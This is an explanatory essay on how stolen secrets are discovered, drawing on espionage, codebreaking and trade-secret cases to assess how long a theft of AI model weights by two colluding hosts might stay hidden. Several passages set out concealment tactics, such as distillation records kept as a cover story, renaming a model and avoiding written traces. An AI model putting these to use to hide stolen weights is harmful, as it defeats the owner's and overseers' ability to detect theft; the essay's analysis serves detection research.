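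A private company also has no duty to open its records to historians after 30 years, and it may routinely delete old files. Outsiders are more likely to read the records if the host goes bankrupt or another company buys it. The new managers would have the disks and the correspondence, and would have had no part in the theft. But they might not tell the model's owner, because they want to keep a valuable model or avoid a lawsuit.

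## Use of the stolen secret as evidence of the theft

Thieves can destroy letters and wipe disks, but most steal a secret in order to use it, and the owner may see the result. For example, a competitor may start selling a product that should have taken it years to develop. The owner may learn only that a rival has a new capability. If the owner can examine the rival's product, it may be able to show that the rival copied the secret instead of working it out independently. To identify the thief, the owner usually also needs other evidence, such as travel records or computer logs.

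### A bomb test that showed only a capability

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, in what is now Kazakhstan. It did not announce the test and, according to History News Network, did not know that the United States could detect one. The National Security Archive traces the American detection system to September 1947, when Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, made the Army's air force responsible for detection. By the usual account, an aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska on 3 September 1949 collected radioactive dust on a paper filter.

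The dust alone was not conclusive. Burr, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, counts this as the system's 112th alert, and the previous 111 had natural causes such as earthquakes. On 9 September the director of the CIA could tell President Truman only of abnormal radioactive contamination in the North Pacific, according to Foreign Policy. More aircraft then collected samples, Los Alamos and a private laboratory called Tracerlab analysed them, and the Americans secretly consulted the British. Truman announced the test on 23 September, 25 days after it took place.

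Debris samples from the Soviet test showed that there had been a nuclear explosion and, by the usual account, that the bomb contained plutonium. They could not show whether the design was stolen, because a plutonium bomb built from stolen drawings leaves much the same debris as one its builders designed themselves. The test came one to four years earlier than American analysts had expected, but this did not prove theft either, since the analysts might have underestimated Soviet physicists. Investigators learned about Klaus Fuchs from intercepted telegrams.

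The design of the first Soviet bomb was largely American. Fuchs's confession in January 1950 showed what the Soviets had received, but not how closely they had followed it. According to published accounts, Russian weapon scientists did not acknowledge until the early 1990s that the bomb was a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. They had a design of their own that they thought was better, but the American one had already worked.

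### Hacking tools in use before the leak

In August 2016 the Shadow Brokers, the group whose leak led the FBI to Harold Martin, began publishing tools that belonged to the NSA, which security companies call the Equation Group. The group released samples, offered the rest to the highest bidder and published a large collection in April 2017. A month later, the WannaCry ransomware used one of these tools, EternalBlue, to spread around the world. Because the group had put the tools online, the NSA could learn that it had lost them without analysing anything. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the tools.

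Another group had been using some of the tools before the Shadow Brokers published anything. *Buckeye*, a May 2019 report by the security company Symantec, describes attacks by a hacking group of that name, which other researchers link to China. On 31 March 2016 the group attacked a target in Hong Kong and, an hour later, an educational institution in Belgium. In these attacks it installed a version of DoublePulsar, a program that gives an intruder continuing access to a computer. The Shadow Brokers did not publish DoublePulsar until a year later.

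Symantec found the two versions similar enough to have a common origin, but Buckeye's worked on newer versions of Windows and had an extra layer of disguise, possibly added by the original authors. Buckeye had therefore probably not got its version from the Shadow Brokers. Outsiders had no original to compare with Buckeye's version until April 2017. Eric Chien, a security director at Symantec, told CBS News that the group had used the tools for two years "without anyone noticing". He could speak only for outsiders, because the NSA was very unlikely to announce that it had recognised its own tool in someone else's attack.

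How Buckeye got the tools is still unknown. Symantec suggests that the group may have recorded network traffic during an Equation Group attack and rebuilt the tools from it. In that case, the NSA exposed the tools by using them, and nobody had to break into the agency or betray it. Symantec found less support for theft from a poorly secured server or a leak by a disloyal insider.

It is unclear who was using the tools by the end. Buckeye seemed to stop operating in mid-2017, and US prosecutors charged three alleged members that November, but someone kept using the same tools until at least September 2018.

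### A turbine that would not stop

American Superconductor (AMSC), a Massachusetts company, showed that a customer had copied its software and identified who had taken it. AMSC made the control systems for wind turbines built by Sinovel, a Chinese company that provided more than two-thirds of AMSC's revenue in 2010. On 31 March 2011, Sinovel refused a shipment worth $70 million without giving a clear reason. AMSC spent the following months trying to save the relationship.

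That June, three AMSC technicians climbed a Sinovel turbine in the Gobi Desert to investigate a fault. AMSC had been testing new software on this turbine (Riley and Vance, 2012, *China Corporate Espionage Boom Knocks Wind Out of U.S. Companies*). The software should have shut the turbine down when the trial ended several weeks earlier, but the blades were still turning. The technicians copied the program and sent it to AMSC's research centre in Klagenfurt, Austria, where engineers recognised an altered version of their own work. The alterations showed that Sinovel had the source code, the form in which programmers write and change software. AMSC kept this code on a server with no internet connection. Daniel McGahn, the chief executive, heard the news on 15 June.

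McGahn was fairly sure that Sinovel could not have broken the encryption on AMSC's products, according to GBH's *It was a company with a lot of promise* (2018), so AMSC looked for an insider with the access, motive and skill to have supplied the code. Riley and Vance report that the company narrowed the search to three employees in Klagenfurt. Log files showed that someone had loaded the altered code onto the turbine on 2 and 10 June, and two of the three had not been in China then.

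The third, Dejan Karabasevic, had given notice in March but still had his company email account. He was reading it in China, from network addresses that matched Sinovel's offices and wind farms. Specialists recovered hundreds of messages he had tried to delete from his company laptop, including one in which he sent the source code to a Sinovel employee. He confessed to the Austrian police and received a year in jail. Investigators found his $1.7 million contract in a locked closet in a Beijing apartment that Sinovel had provided.

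McGahn had trusted the encryption too much. In July AMSC's investigators opened a Sinovel turbine at another site and found an older version of the control software. Sinovel had obtained that version the year before, and its engineers had decrypted it. AMSC had apparently not noticed this earlier copying. AMSC's case against Karabasevic therefore rested on the logs, his travel and his messages, not on the argument that only an insider could have done it.

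The U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group for Theft* dates the theft of the source code to 7 March 2011, so AMSC had good evidence of it after 100 days. AMSC found out so quickly because Sinovel ran the code in machines that AMSC's own technicians serviced. Sinovel also used the code widely, in more than 1,000 turbines by July according to AMSC.

Sinovel even installed the software in several turbines in Massachusetts, AMSC's home state. The American builders and operators of those turbines helped the investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sinovel Corporation and Three Individuals Charged in Wisconsin*. Sinovel argued that no evidence showed Karabasevic had taken the code without permission, but a jury convicted the company in January 2018. The court put AMSC's losses at more than $550 million and imposed the maximum fine of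 $1.5 million. Sinovel also agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million.

### How the Allies hid that they were reading Enigma

Sinovel might have kept its secret longer if its turbine had stopped when AMSC expected it to. During the Second World War, the British took much more trouble to hide that they were reading German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine. By the usual account, Polish mathematicians first solved Enigma in 1932 and gave their methods to Britain and France in July 1939. Like a thief using a stolen secret, the British had to avoid revealing what they had, although reading an enemy's messages is not theft in the ordinary sense. If the Germans noticed, they would change their ciphers, and the intelligence, known as Ultra, would stop.

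The British therefore invented cover stories. When a decrypted message gave the position of a convoy carrying supplies to German forces in North Africa, the British often sent a reconnaissance aircraft over it before they attacked. The convoy's crew reported the aircraft, which gave the Germans another explanation for how the British had found the convoy. The aircraft's crew usually did not know why they were searching that stretch of sea. Reports based on Ultra could also attribute the information to an invented agent or a captured document, so most readers did not learn its real source either.

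The British also restricted Ultra to a few senior officers, who received it through special units that took the messages back or destroyed them. The rules forbade any action that the Germans could explain only by concluding that their cipher had been broken.

Such limits were hard to keep to. In June 1941 decrypted messages revealed the positions of tankers and supply ships that Germany had sent to support the battleship Bismarck and other warships. According to published accounts, the Admiralty decided to spare two of them because sinking them all might look suspicious. British warships then came across both by chance, and Germany lost nearly all of its tankers and supply ships in the group within a few weeks.

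The German navy investigated these losses and concluded that Enigma was still secure. The losses suggested that the British knew where the ships were, but the investigators could think of several explanations other than a broken cipher, including spies, radio direction-finding and bad luck. They also believed that Enigma had too many possible settings for anyone to solve it regularly. In February 1942 the navy nevertheless gave its Atlantic submarines a more complex version of the machine. The Allies could not read most of the submarines' messages for about ten months, so even a vague suspicion could do serious harm to the side that was keeping the secret.

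The famous story that Churchill knew the Germans would bomb Coventry in November 1940 and sacrificed the city to protect Ultra is probably untrue. Historians who have studied the surviving papers generally conclude that the decrypted messages did not identify Coventry as the target in time.

Few members of the public knew that the Allies had read Enigma until Gustave Bertrand, a former French intelligence officer, described the work in a book in 1973. F. W. Winterbotham, who had helped organise the distribution of Ultra, published a British account the next year. The British had been reading Enigma regularly since 1940, more than 30 years before the public learned of it.

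Soviet intelligence had known about the codebreaking since the war. John Cairncross, a Soviet agent, worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in 1942 and 1943 and passed decrypted German messages to Moscow. The cover stories could not deceive him, because he handled the messages himself. Moscow had no reason to tell Germany, its enemy, or to reveal that it had an agent at Bletchley Park.

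Two hosts that had pooled their shares of a model could limit their use of it in similar ways. They could run it only for their own programmers and researchers, not for customers. The owner might notice that both companies were writing better software, but that could have many other explanations.

### An engineer on a stage in Beijing

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, told an audience of investors that he could reproduce his employer's technology. He had worked on the software that lets thousands of chips train AI models together. The original indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024), alleges that he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. The files described Google's chips and the software that runs its data centres. Prosecutors did not accuse him of taking model weights.

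Google's software monitored uploads, but Ding had first pasted the material into a notes program on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs. According to The Wire China's account of the trial, a Google security employee testified that this removed details the monitoring relied on, such as the author's name and the source folder. The software also recorded about six million events a day, so investigators could not review each one.

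Ding founded a company in China, Zhisuan, without telling Google. On 24 November 2023 he presented it to investors at a conference in Beijing. He claimed on a slide that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build computing systems of this size. The next day the organisers published a summary that described his work at Google. That week he also sent a Zhisuan chat group a document in which the company proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's system.

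Google still nearly missed Ding's theft. On 2 December he uploaded more files to another personal account, and this time Google noticed. An investigator spoke to him by video on 8 December. Ding said that he had no plans to leave Google, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. The investigator did not know that Ding was in China during the call, and closed the case. By then, the summary of Ding's presentation had been public for about two weeks.

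Around 29 December, three days after Ding resigned, Google learned that he had appeared at the conference as Zhisuan's chief executive. It suspended his access, searched his network activity history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

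Google therefore discovered the main copying about 19 months after it began, and only because someone outside the company reported the presentation. That person has not been publicly identified, according to The Wire China. The presentation did not show that Ding had taken any files, since an engineer may remember a good deal about his work without copying it, but it gave Google a reason to look at old records it had kept.

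Ding's case also shows that a thief can be caught before anyone proves he used the secret. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone or opened them after the upload. His lawyer told the jury that he had never used them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The defence also argued that the files were not trade secrets, because more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of them.

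On 29 January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. In August the judge overturned the seven espionage convictions and let the others stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge found evidence only that Ding wanted to make money from the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

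On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Ding was appealing in October, when the US State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

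### Models that users recognised

Users have several times suspected that a new AI model was someone else's. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted the weights of a language model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. According to published accounts, people who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of a model the French company Mistral offered only through its own service. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an older Mistral model. This resembles theft by a host, because Mistral had trusted the customer with a copy. But the anonymous user let anyone download and test the weights, which two hosts with a valuable secret would not do.

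A 2025 dispute over Huawei's Pangu models was about the weights themselves. An anonymous group compared the published weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro with those of Qwen 2.5, a model from another Chinese company, Alibaba. The group measured how widely the weights in each of the models' many layers were spread around their average. It calculated a correlation of 0.927 between the two sets of measurements, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. The group concluded that Huawei had started from Alibaba's model and trained it further.

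Huawei denied this and said it had developed the model itself. Critics reported that the same test found high correlations between models with no known connection. An anonymous author who claimed to work on Pangu then accused the team of relabelling other companies' models, but outsiders could not confirm the author's identity. Since Alibaba had published Qwen's weights for others to use, the dispute was about honesty and licence terms, not a stolen secret. It still shows that people can disagree about whether one model comes from another even when they have both sets of weights.

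In a similar case in March 2026, a model's name revealed its origin. Cursor, an American company that makes programming software, released a coding model called Composer 2 without saying what it was based on. According to published accounts, a user examining the software's network traffic found a model name beginning with "kimi", the name of a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor then acknowledged that it had started from Kimi K2.5 and trained it further. Moonshot said the use was authorised. Someone hosting a stolen model could avoid this mistake by changing one line of text.

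### Why a resemblance proves little

An owner who has neither the suspect model's weights nor a telltale name can only compare how the two models behave. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, has made that comparison much less useful. A distilled model may pick up the original's common phrases, its way of laying out an argument and some of its mistakes, and may even give the original's name when a user asks what it is. Distilling a model may break its owner's terms of use.

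The NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US cybersecurity agency) say that this now happens on a very large scale. Their September warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), accuses six companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of extracting billions of tokens from American models in millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies accuse Moonshot, for example, of training its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. They also say that the companies try to avoid detection by spreading their requests over many services and using intermediaries that hide where the requests come from.

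The agencies have an interest in presenting the threat as serious, and the companies might dispute particular claims. But an owner cannot treat a resemblance as a sign of stolen weights if even a fraction of this is true. Suppose that 100 models compete with the owner's, as in this invented example:

| How the competitor made its model | Number of models | Number that closely resemble the owner's |
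|---|---|---|
| Ran stolen weights | 1 | 1 |
| Distilled the owner's model | 30 | 24 |
| Neither | 69 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 26 |

Only one of the 26 similar models runs on stolen weights, so the chance that a similar model is the stolen one is about 4%. If nobody distilled models, one or two of the other 99 might still look similar by coincidence, and the chance would be between a third and a half. The stolen model resembles the original equally closely in both cases. The resemblance is weaker evidence of theft only because distillation, which is innocent or at least less serious, has become a common explanation for it.

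The owner also can't conclude from a lack of resemblance that a suspect model wasn't stolen. Hosts that had restored a model could train it further to change its style. And the owner may have changed its own model since the theft, in which case it would have to compare the suspect model with an old version.

Some similarities would be stronger evidence than a shared style. An owner could train its model to give a particular odd answer to a meaningless phrase, and then keep the phrase secret. A copy of the weights would produce the same answer, but a distilled model probably wouldn't, because whoever distilled it would probably never have sent the phrase. The owner would have to plant the phrase before splitting the weights, though, and further training could weaken the response. The agencies instead recommend slightly altering the answers when a customer seems to be distilling the model.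 Finding those alterations in a competitor's model would suggest distillation rather than theft of the weights.

Distillation could also give two hosts a cover story, as the reconnaissance aircraft did for the British. Before using the restored model, they could send the owner's public service a few million questions through ordinary accounts and keep the records. If the owner later complained that their model resembled its own, they could produce the records and admit only to breaking the terms of use.

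## Thefts missing from the record, and how they distort the statistics

Every theft in the earlier sections eventually came to light, because a theft has to become known before anyone can write about it. These cases therefore don't show how often thefts are exposed. Suppose thieves copy 100 secrets and 30 of the thefts become known. A historian who collects the known cases will have 30 thefts. If the thieves had copied 1,000 secrets and the same 30 thefts had become known, the historian would have the same collection, but the chance of exposure would have been 3% instead of 30%.

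Hidden thefts seldom leave traces anyone can count. The Venona messages are an exception. They contain at least 175 cover names that nobody has matched to a person.

Hidden thieves probably also differ from known ones. Taylor and Snow were amazed at how foolishly many of the 139 Americans in their database had behaved. One man told a stranger in a bar, who turned out to be an off-duty policeman, that he wanted to sell secrets to the Soviets. At least 16 people had telephoned or walked into the Soviet embassy since 1976 to offer secrets, and Taylor and Snow report that the FBI caught them all. Daniel Richardson, for example, a tank instructor whom the US Army had demoted for lateness, rang the embassy and ended up handing a training manual and tank circuitry to FBI agents posing as Soviets.

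A caller whom the FBI missed would enter the database only if something else exposed him later. Ronald Pelton is in it because a defector described him five years after his call. Nobody knows how many other callers were never identified. Taylor and Snow worry that a spy with good technique might be very difficult to catch.

### Three generations of American spies

PERSEREC, the Defense Department research centre that counted 117 American spies in 1992, has kept extending its list. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) lists 150 people, *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) lists 173, and *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) lists 209. These counts rely mainly on public sources. They include people convicted in court, as well as some who defected, died before trial or received immunity, if the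 evidence against them was clear.

The 2017 edition sorts the spies by the year in which they began:

| | Began 1947–79 | Began 1980–89 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught before passing anything | 6 | 29 | 19 |
| Spied for less than a year | 14 | 10 | 14 |
| Spied for one to five years | 23 | 16 | 22 |
| Spied for five years or more | 25 | 19 | 12 |
| All spies on the list | 68 | 74 | 67 |
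| Share who spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

Herbig calls the fall in long spying careers heartening for counterespionage. But the figures measure how long people spied, which can be much shorter than the time it took to expose them. Robert Lipka, for example, had stopped spying more than 20 years before his arrest.

The share of long careers first fell from 37% to 26% because many young servicemen tried to sell secrets in the 1980s, and the authorities caught most of them before they had passed anything. These failures lower the share even if successful spies last as long as before. Among spies who did pass information, 40% of the earliest group lasted five years or more, compared with 42% of the 1980s group and 25% of the latest group. On this measure, the whole fall comes in the group that began after 1990, whose spies investigators have had the least time to discover.

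### More arrests at the first attempt

Taylor and Snow found a change that seems to support the same conclusion. Among detected spies other than defectors, the share caught on their first attempt rose from 23% in 1945–1977 to 38% from 1978 to the mid-1990s.

Taylor and Snow give much of the credit to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. Before then, presidents and attorneys general approved national security wiretaps without a warrant. Courts often rejected the resulting evidence, and the FBI became reluctant to use it. The act created a court that could approve such wiretaps in secret, under rules that other courts accepted. Attorneys general approved an average of 177 warrantless surveillances a year between 1965 and 1974, while the new court approved about 530 a year between 1980 and 1994. They also credit more skilful counterintelligence and the Carter administration's decision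 to prosecute spies more vigorously.

PERSEREC suggested another possible explanation in 1992, which was that more people might have been trying to spy and doing it badly. It thought this was as likely as an improvement in counterintelligence. The young servicemen of the 1980s fit this explanation well.

The government also influenced which spies the public heard about. According to Herbig and Wiskoff, the CIA and the Justice Department secretly agreed in 1954 to let the CIA alone decide whether to report crimes by its own people. President Ford ended the agreement in 1976. Until then, officials generally preferred to remove a spy quietly or turn him into a double agent, because a trial might reveal secrets and invite retaliation against American agents abroad. Norman Rees, who passed oil industry secrets to the Soviet Union from 1942 to 1971, became a double agent after the FBI uncovered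 him. He killed himself when he learned the press was about to name him.

Griffin Bell, who became attorney general in 1977, believed he could prosecute spies without revealing the secrets. A 1980 law helped by letting judges examine classified evidence in closed hearings and give the court a summary instead of the full text.

In 1965 a commander might have quietly discharged a serviceman caught on his first attempt to spy. Twenty years later the same man would probably have been tried, and so added to the lists of known spies. The share of known spies caught on their first attempt could therefore have risen even if the FBI had become no better at catching them. Herbig and Wiskoff consider changes in prosecution policy the main reason spying by Americans seems to rise and fall over time.

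### How a closing date removes the long cases

A list of known thefts can also understate the average delay before discovery, because it leaves out thefts that surface after the list is closed. Suppose that thieves copy 100 secrets in 2000, and that half the thefts surface after one year and half after 20. A researcher who closes the list in 2010 will find 50 thefts, each with a delay of one year. The true average delay is 10.5 years, but the 50 thefts that take 20 years to surface are missing from the list. Statisticians call this bias right truncation.

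Right truncation can also create a trend where there is none. In this invented example, thieves copy ten secrets every year from 1980 to 2009, half the thefts still surface after one year and half after 20, and the researcher closes the list at the end of 2010:

| Decade of the theft | Thefts | Thefts on the list | Share of listed thefts that took 20 years to surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 100 | 100 | 50% |
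| 1990s | 100 | 55 | 9% |
| 2000s | 100 | 50 | 0% |

The researcher might wrongly conclude that the security services had eliminated long thefts, although nothing has changed in 30 years. A fairer comparison would give every decade's thefts the same amount of time to surface. The researcher could count only the thefts that surfaced within a year, and would then find 50 in each decade. That count would correctly show no trend, but it would exclude the thefts that take longer to surface.

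Epidemiologists had the same difficulty in the 1980s when they tried to measure how long HIV takes to cause AIDS. By the usual account, they could date infections from blood transfusions, but their data included only people who were already ill. The average delay among those patients was two or three years, whereas later estimates for untreated adults were around ten.

### How much of the fall could be truncation

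Some spies were added to the PERSEREC list only in later editions. The number of people known to have started spying in the 1980s was 64 in the 2002 edition, 70 in 2008 and 74 in 2017. Between the 2008 and 2017 editions, the 1980s group grew by four and the earliest group by two. All six net additions were people who had spied for five years or more, while the numbers with shorter careers did not change.

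Not all of the six were new discoveries, since Herbig says a few older spies were added to the list only when material about them became available. She names Marta Velazquez as one who did come to light after 2008. According to published accounts, in 2013 prosecutors made public their charges that Velazquez, a former US government lawyer, had begun working for Cuba about 30 years earlier.

The group that began after 1990 will presumably gain late cases too. If it gained seven more spies with long careers and nobody else, it would have 19 long careers among 74 people, the same as the 1980s group. Matching the earliest group's 37% would take 20 such additions. The 1980s group gained four in nine years, so seven seems quite possible and 20 seems unlikely, though not impossible. Truncation could therefore explain the fall from 26% to 18%, while the earlier fall from 37% to 26% comes mainly from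 the failed volunteers of the 1980s.

Another problem with the latest group is that it includes people who started after 2010, some as late as 2015. The list ends in 2015, so they had no time to complete five years.

Herbig warned in 2008 that the proportions for the most recent group might change as more cases came to light. The warning also applies to the 2017 figures.

### An ambassador who spied for Cuba

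Manuel Rocha's case shows how late spying can surface. The United States charged him in December 2023 with spying for Cuba for 40 years, according to DW's *US charges former diplomat with spying for Cuba* (2023). When he pleaded guilty, he admitted spying from 1973 until his arrest, according to the Justice Department. He joined the State Department in 1981, served on the National Security Council in 1994 and 1995, worked at the US mission in Havana and was ambassador to Bolivia from 2000 to 2002. He was sentenced to 15 years, the maximum for the charges.

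The FBI got its best evidence from Rocha himself. In 2022 and 2023 an undercover agent met him, posing as a new contact from Cuban intelligence, and Rocha talked proudly about his decades of work and called the United States "the enemy". According to published accounts, a Cuban defector had accused him in about 2006, but the former CIA officer who heard the accusation thought it was a smear. Rocha had already left the State Department by then.

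PERSEREC's list, which closed in 2015, omits Rocha, who had by then been working for Cuba for about 42 years, longer than almost anyone on it. Adding him would not reduce the fall in the share of long careers in Herbig's figures, because he began in 1973 and so belongs to the earliest group, whose share would rise from 37% to 38%. But a spy who started in 1993 and stayed hidden for as long as Rocha did would not surface until 2043, and so would also be missing from the list.

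Truncation affects thefts of AI models even more strongly, because companies have had models worth stealing for only a few years. Google discovered Linwei Ding's main copying after about 19 months, and Mistral confirmed the leak of its model within days of its appearance online. Such cases don't show that AI thefts surface quickly. If two hosts had pooled their shares of a model in 2024 and the theft took 20 years to surface, no list compiled before 2044 would include it.

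### A cipher company that belonged to the CIA

Customers of Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, heard warnings about the company for decades before they learned the full story. By the usual account, the CIA and the West German intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought it in 1970. It sold machines to more than 100 countries, including Iran, Argentina, India and Pakistan. American codebreakers had designed or altered the workings of many of the machines so that the two services could read the customers' messages.

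A cipher machine of this kind turns a short secret key into a long stream of digits and adds the stream to the message, much as a Soviet clerk added numbers from his pad. The rigged machines' streams looked random, but they repeated or followed a pattern soon enough for someone who knew the weakness to work out the rest of the stream. Customers could test a machine and find that it enciphered and deciphered correctly.

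Suspicion grew in 1986, when President Reagan cited intercepted Libyan messages as evidence that Libya had ordered the bombing of a Berlin nightclub. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman who apparently did not know who owned his employer, and held him for nine months. The company paid for his release, then dismissed him and asked him to repay the money, and he told his story to journalists. In December 1995 *The Baltimore Sun* reported in detail that the National Security Agency had rigged Crypto AG's machines.

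The company denied everything. Several governments suspended their contracts, but others kept buying, and even Iran reportedly soon resumed its purchases. The BND sold its stake to the CIA in 1993, partly because it feared exposure, and the CIA kept the company until 2018. In February 2020, *The Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF published the full account, based largely on the two services' own internal histories.

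How long the Crypto AG operation stayed hidden depends on what counts as good evidence. A newspaper published a detailed accusation about 25 years after the company's purchase in 1970, and the documents that settled the matter came out after 50 years. A researcher compiling a list of thefts in 2019 might reasonably have left Crypto AG out or marked it as an allegation. Anyone who accepted only official admissions and court verdicts would have missed one of the most productive intelligence operations of the Cold War, which stayed hidden for longer than the Allies' success against Enigma.

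According to published accounts, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry concluded in November 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services owned the company. Swiss intelligence had told neither the company's customers nor the public.

### Intruders who stay in computer networks

Security companies publish figures on dwell time, which is how long intruders stay in a network before anyone notices. In the break-ins that Mandiant, a Google-owned company, investigated in 2025, the median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before (*M-Trends 2026 Report*, 2026). It was 122 days for espionage cases and also for cases of North Koreans who had obtained remote IT jobs.

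Victims discovered 52% of the break-ins themselves. Outsiders told them about another 34%, and the attackers announced the remaining 14%. Ransomware attackers have to announce themselves to get paid, and they were the first to tell the victim in 44% of ransomware cases. Among the break-ins that attackers did not announce, victims learned of about 40% from an outsider.

These figures share the weakness of the spy lists, since Mandiant can investigate only intrusions that have been detected. Ransomware enters the data within days because the attackers want attention, whereas a spy still hidden inside a network is not counted at all. The median therefore depends on the mix of cases. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) says the rise from 11 to 14 days probably reflects intruders' growing skill at evading defences. Investigators may also have become better at finding old intrusions, since finding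 more long-hidden intruders raises the median.

The longest intrusions involve BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders continuing access to a network. According to published accounts, Google linked it in September 2025 to a suspected Chinese group that was breaking into law firms and technology companies. The intruders install it on equipment such as routers, which usually can't run security software and have little storage for activity logs. Mandiant puts the average time before detection in these cases at 393 days.

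Many companies delete their logs after 90 days. In an average BRICKSTORM case, a company that does this would have no logs from roughly the first ten months, including the day of the break-in. Investigators may then have to date the break-in by the oldest remaining trace, so the reported dwell time would be shorter than the true one. They may also be unable to tell what the intruders copied. Mandiant warns that a company in this position may have to assume the worst and tell its customers so. Someone counting thefts would know that an intrusion occurred, but not whether it included a theft.

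### Estimating a total from two lists

Biologists have a method for estimating how many animals they have not seen. They catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. Later they catch 80 fish and find that 20 of them, or a quarter, have marks. If the second catch is a fair sample, the 100 marked fish must be about a quarter of all the fish in the lake, which gives a total of 400. The general formula is

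N = (a × b) / m

where a and b are the sizes of the two catches, m is the number of fish in both, and N is the estimated total.

Two lists of spies could take the place of the two catches. The method works if every spy has the same chance of appearing on a given list, and if appearing on one list does not change the chance of appearing on the other. Suppose there are really 200 spies and each list contains 100 of them:

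| How the names reached the lists | Names on both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, with an even chance for every spy | 50 | 200 |
| The second compiler copied 80 names from the first list and found 20 new ones | 80 | 125 |
| Careless spies, half the total, had a 90% chance of being on each list, and careful spies a 10% chance | 82 | 122 |
| Secrecy kept most people on the first list off the second | 25 | 400 |

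When compilers copy names from each other's lists, the estimate of the total number of spies comes out too low, because the repeated names make it seem that few spies are missing. Differences in the spies' skill have the same effect even when the compilers work independently, since both keep finding the careless ones. Secrecy makes the estimate too high. The FBI identified Theodore Hall from the Venona intercepts but could not use them in court, so someone comparing Venona names with convictions would find too few matches.

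Taylor and Snow's list of spies is far from independent of PERSEREC's. They write that research on American traitors would have been impossible without the work of PERSEREC and a Defense Department security institute, whose collection of cases was their only source on some spies. Both lists also draw on the same newspapers and trials. A large overlap between them would therefore be weak evidence of how many spies both had missed.

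Both studies knowingly left out Bill Weisband, the Soviet agent who betrayed Venona. Taylor and Snow excluded him because prosecutors had charged him only with failing to appear before a grand jury. Herbig and Wiskoff excluded him because he spied during World War II and the years just after it.

The Venona telegrams and Alexander Vassiliev's notes from the KGB archives would make a better pair, since American codebreakers produced one and a former KGB officer the other. But an important agent was likely to appear in many telegrams and also have a thick file, so the overlap would still be too large and the estimate too low, making it at best a minimum. It would also cover only agents the KGB had written about. If two hosts agreed in conversation to pool their shares of a model and never wrote about it, they could not appear in either kind of source, so the formula could not count them.

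## How the number of people who know affects the chance of exposure

Even if a group writes nothing down, its members can still talk, and a larger group has more people who might. Grimes (2016) turned this idea into a formula in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. He wanted to show that some popular conspiracy theories, such as that NASA faked the moon landings, would need so many participants that one would soon have given the secret away. The formula also works for small groups, such as 20 people who know that two companies have pooled their shares of a model.

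### The formula

L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

L is the chance that the secret has come out after t years. N is the number of people who know it, and p is each person's chance of giving it away in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The notation exp(x) means e to the power x, where e is about 2.718.

The chance that one person keeps the secret for a year is 1 − p. If the N people act independently, the chance that all of them keep it is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as the expected number of leaks in a year and multiplies it by t. He then uses the Poisson distribution, a standard way to model counts of independent events. If x leaks are expected, the chance of none is exp(−x), so the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−x).

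For a small group, the expected number of leaks is very close to N × t × p, where N is the number of people who know, t is the number of years, and p is the chance that any one person leaks in a given year. N × t is the number of person-years of silence required, so 20 people keeping a secret for 10 years adds up to 200 person-years. For enormous groups, the full formula slightly underestimates the risk of exposure, because it never predicts more than one leak a year.

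The formula covers only leaks by insiders. It leaves out intercepted messages, searches and anything else outsiders might do to uncover the secret, all of which make exposure more likely.

### Three scandals and one missing number

Grimes estimated p from three American scandals. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed in 2013 that the National Security Agency was collecting internet users' data through a programme called PRISM. The US Public Health Service studied African-American men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, and left them untreated even after penicillin was known to cure it, until Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, exposed the study in 1972. At the FBI's forensic laboratory, Frederic Whitehurst exposed unreliable methods that had helped convict innocent people.

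Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. An even chance corresponds to 0.69 expected leaks. PRISM lasted six years, which makes about 0.12 leaks a year, and dividing these among the NSA's 30,000 employees gives each of them a yearly chance of about 4 in a million. The last two columns of this table apply each estimate to a smaller group that has to keep a secret for 10 years:

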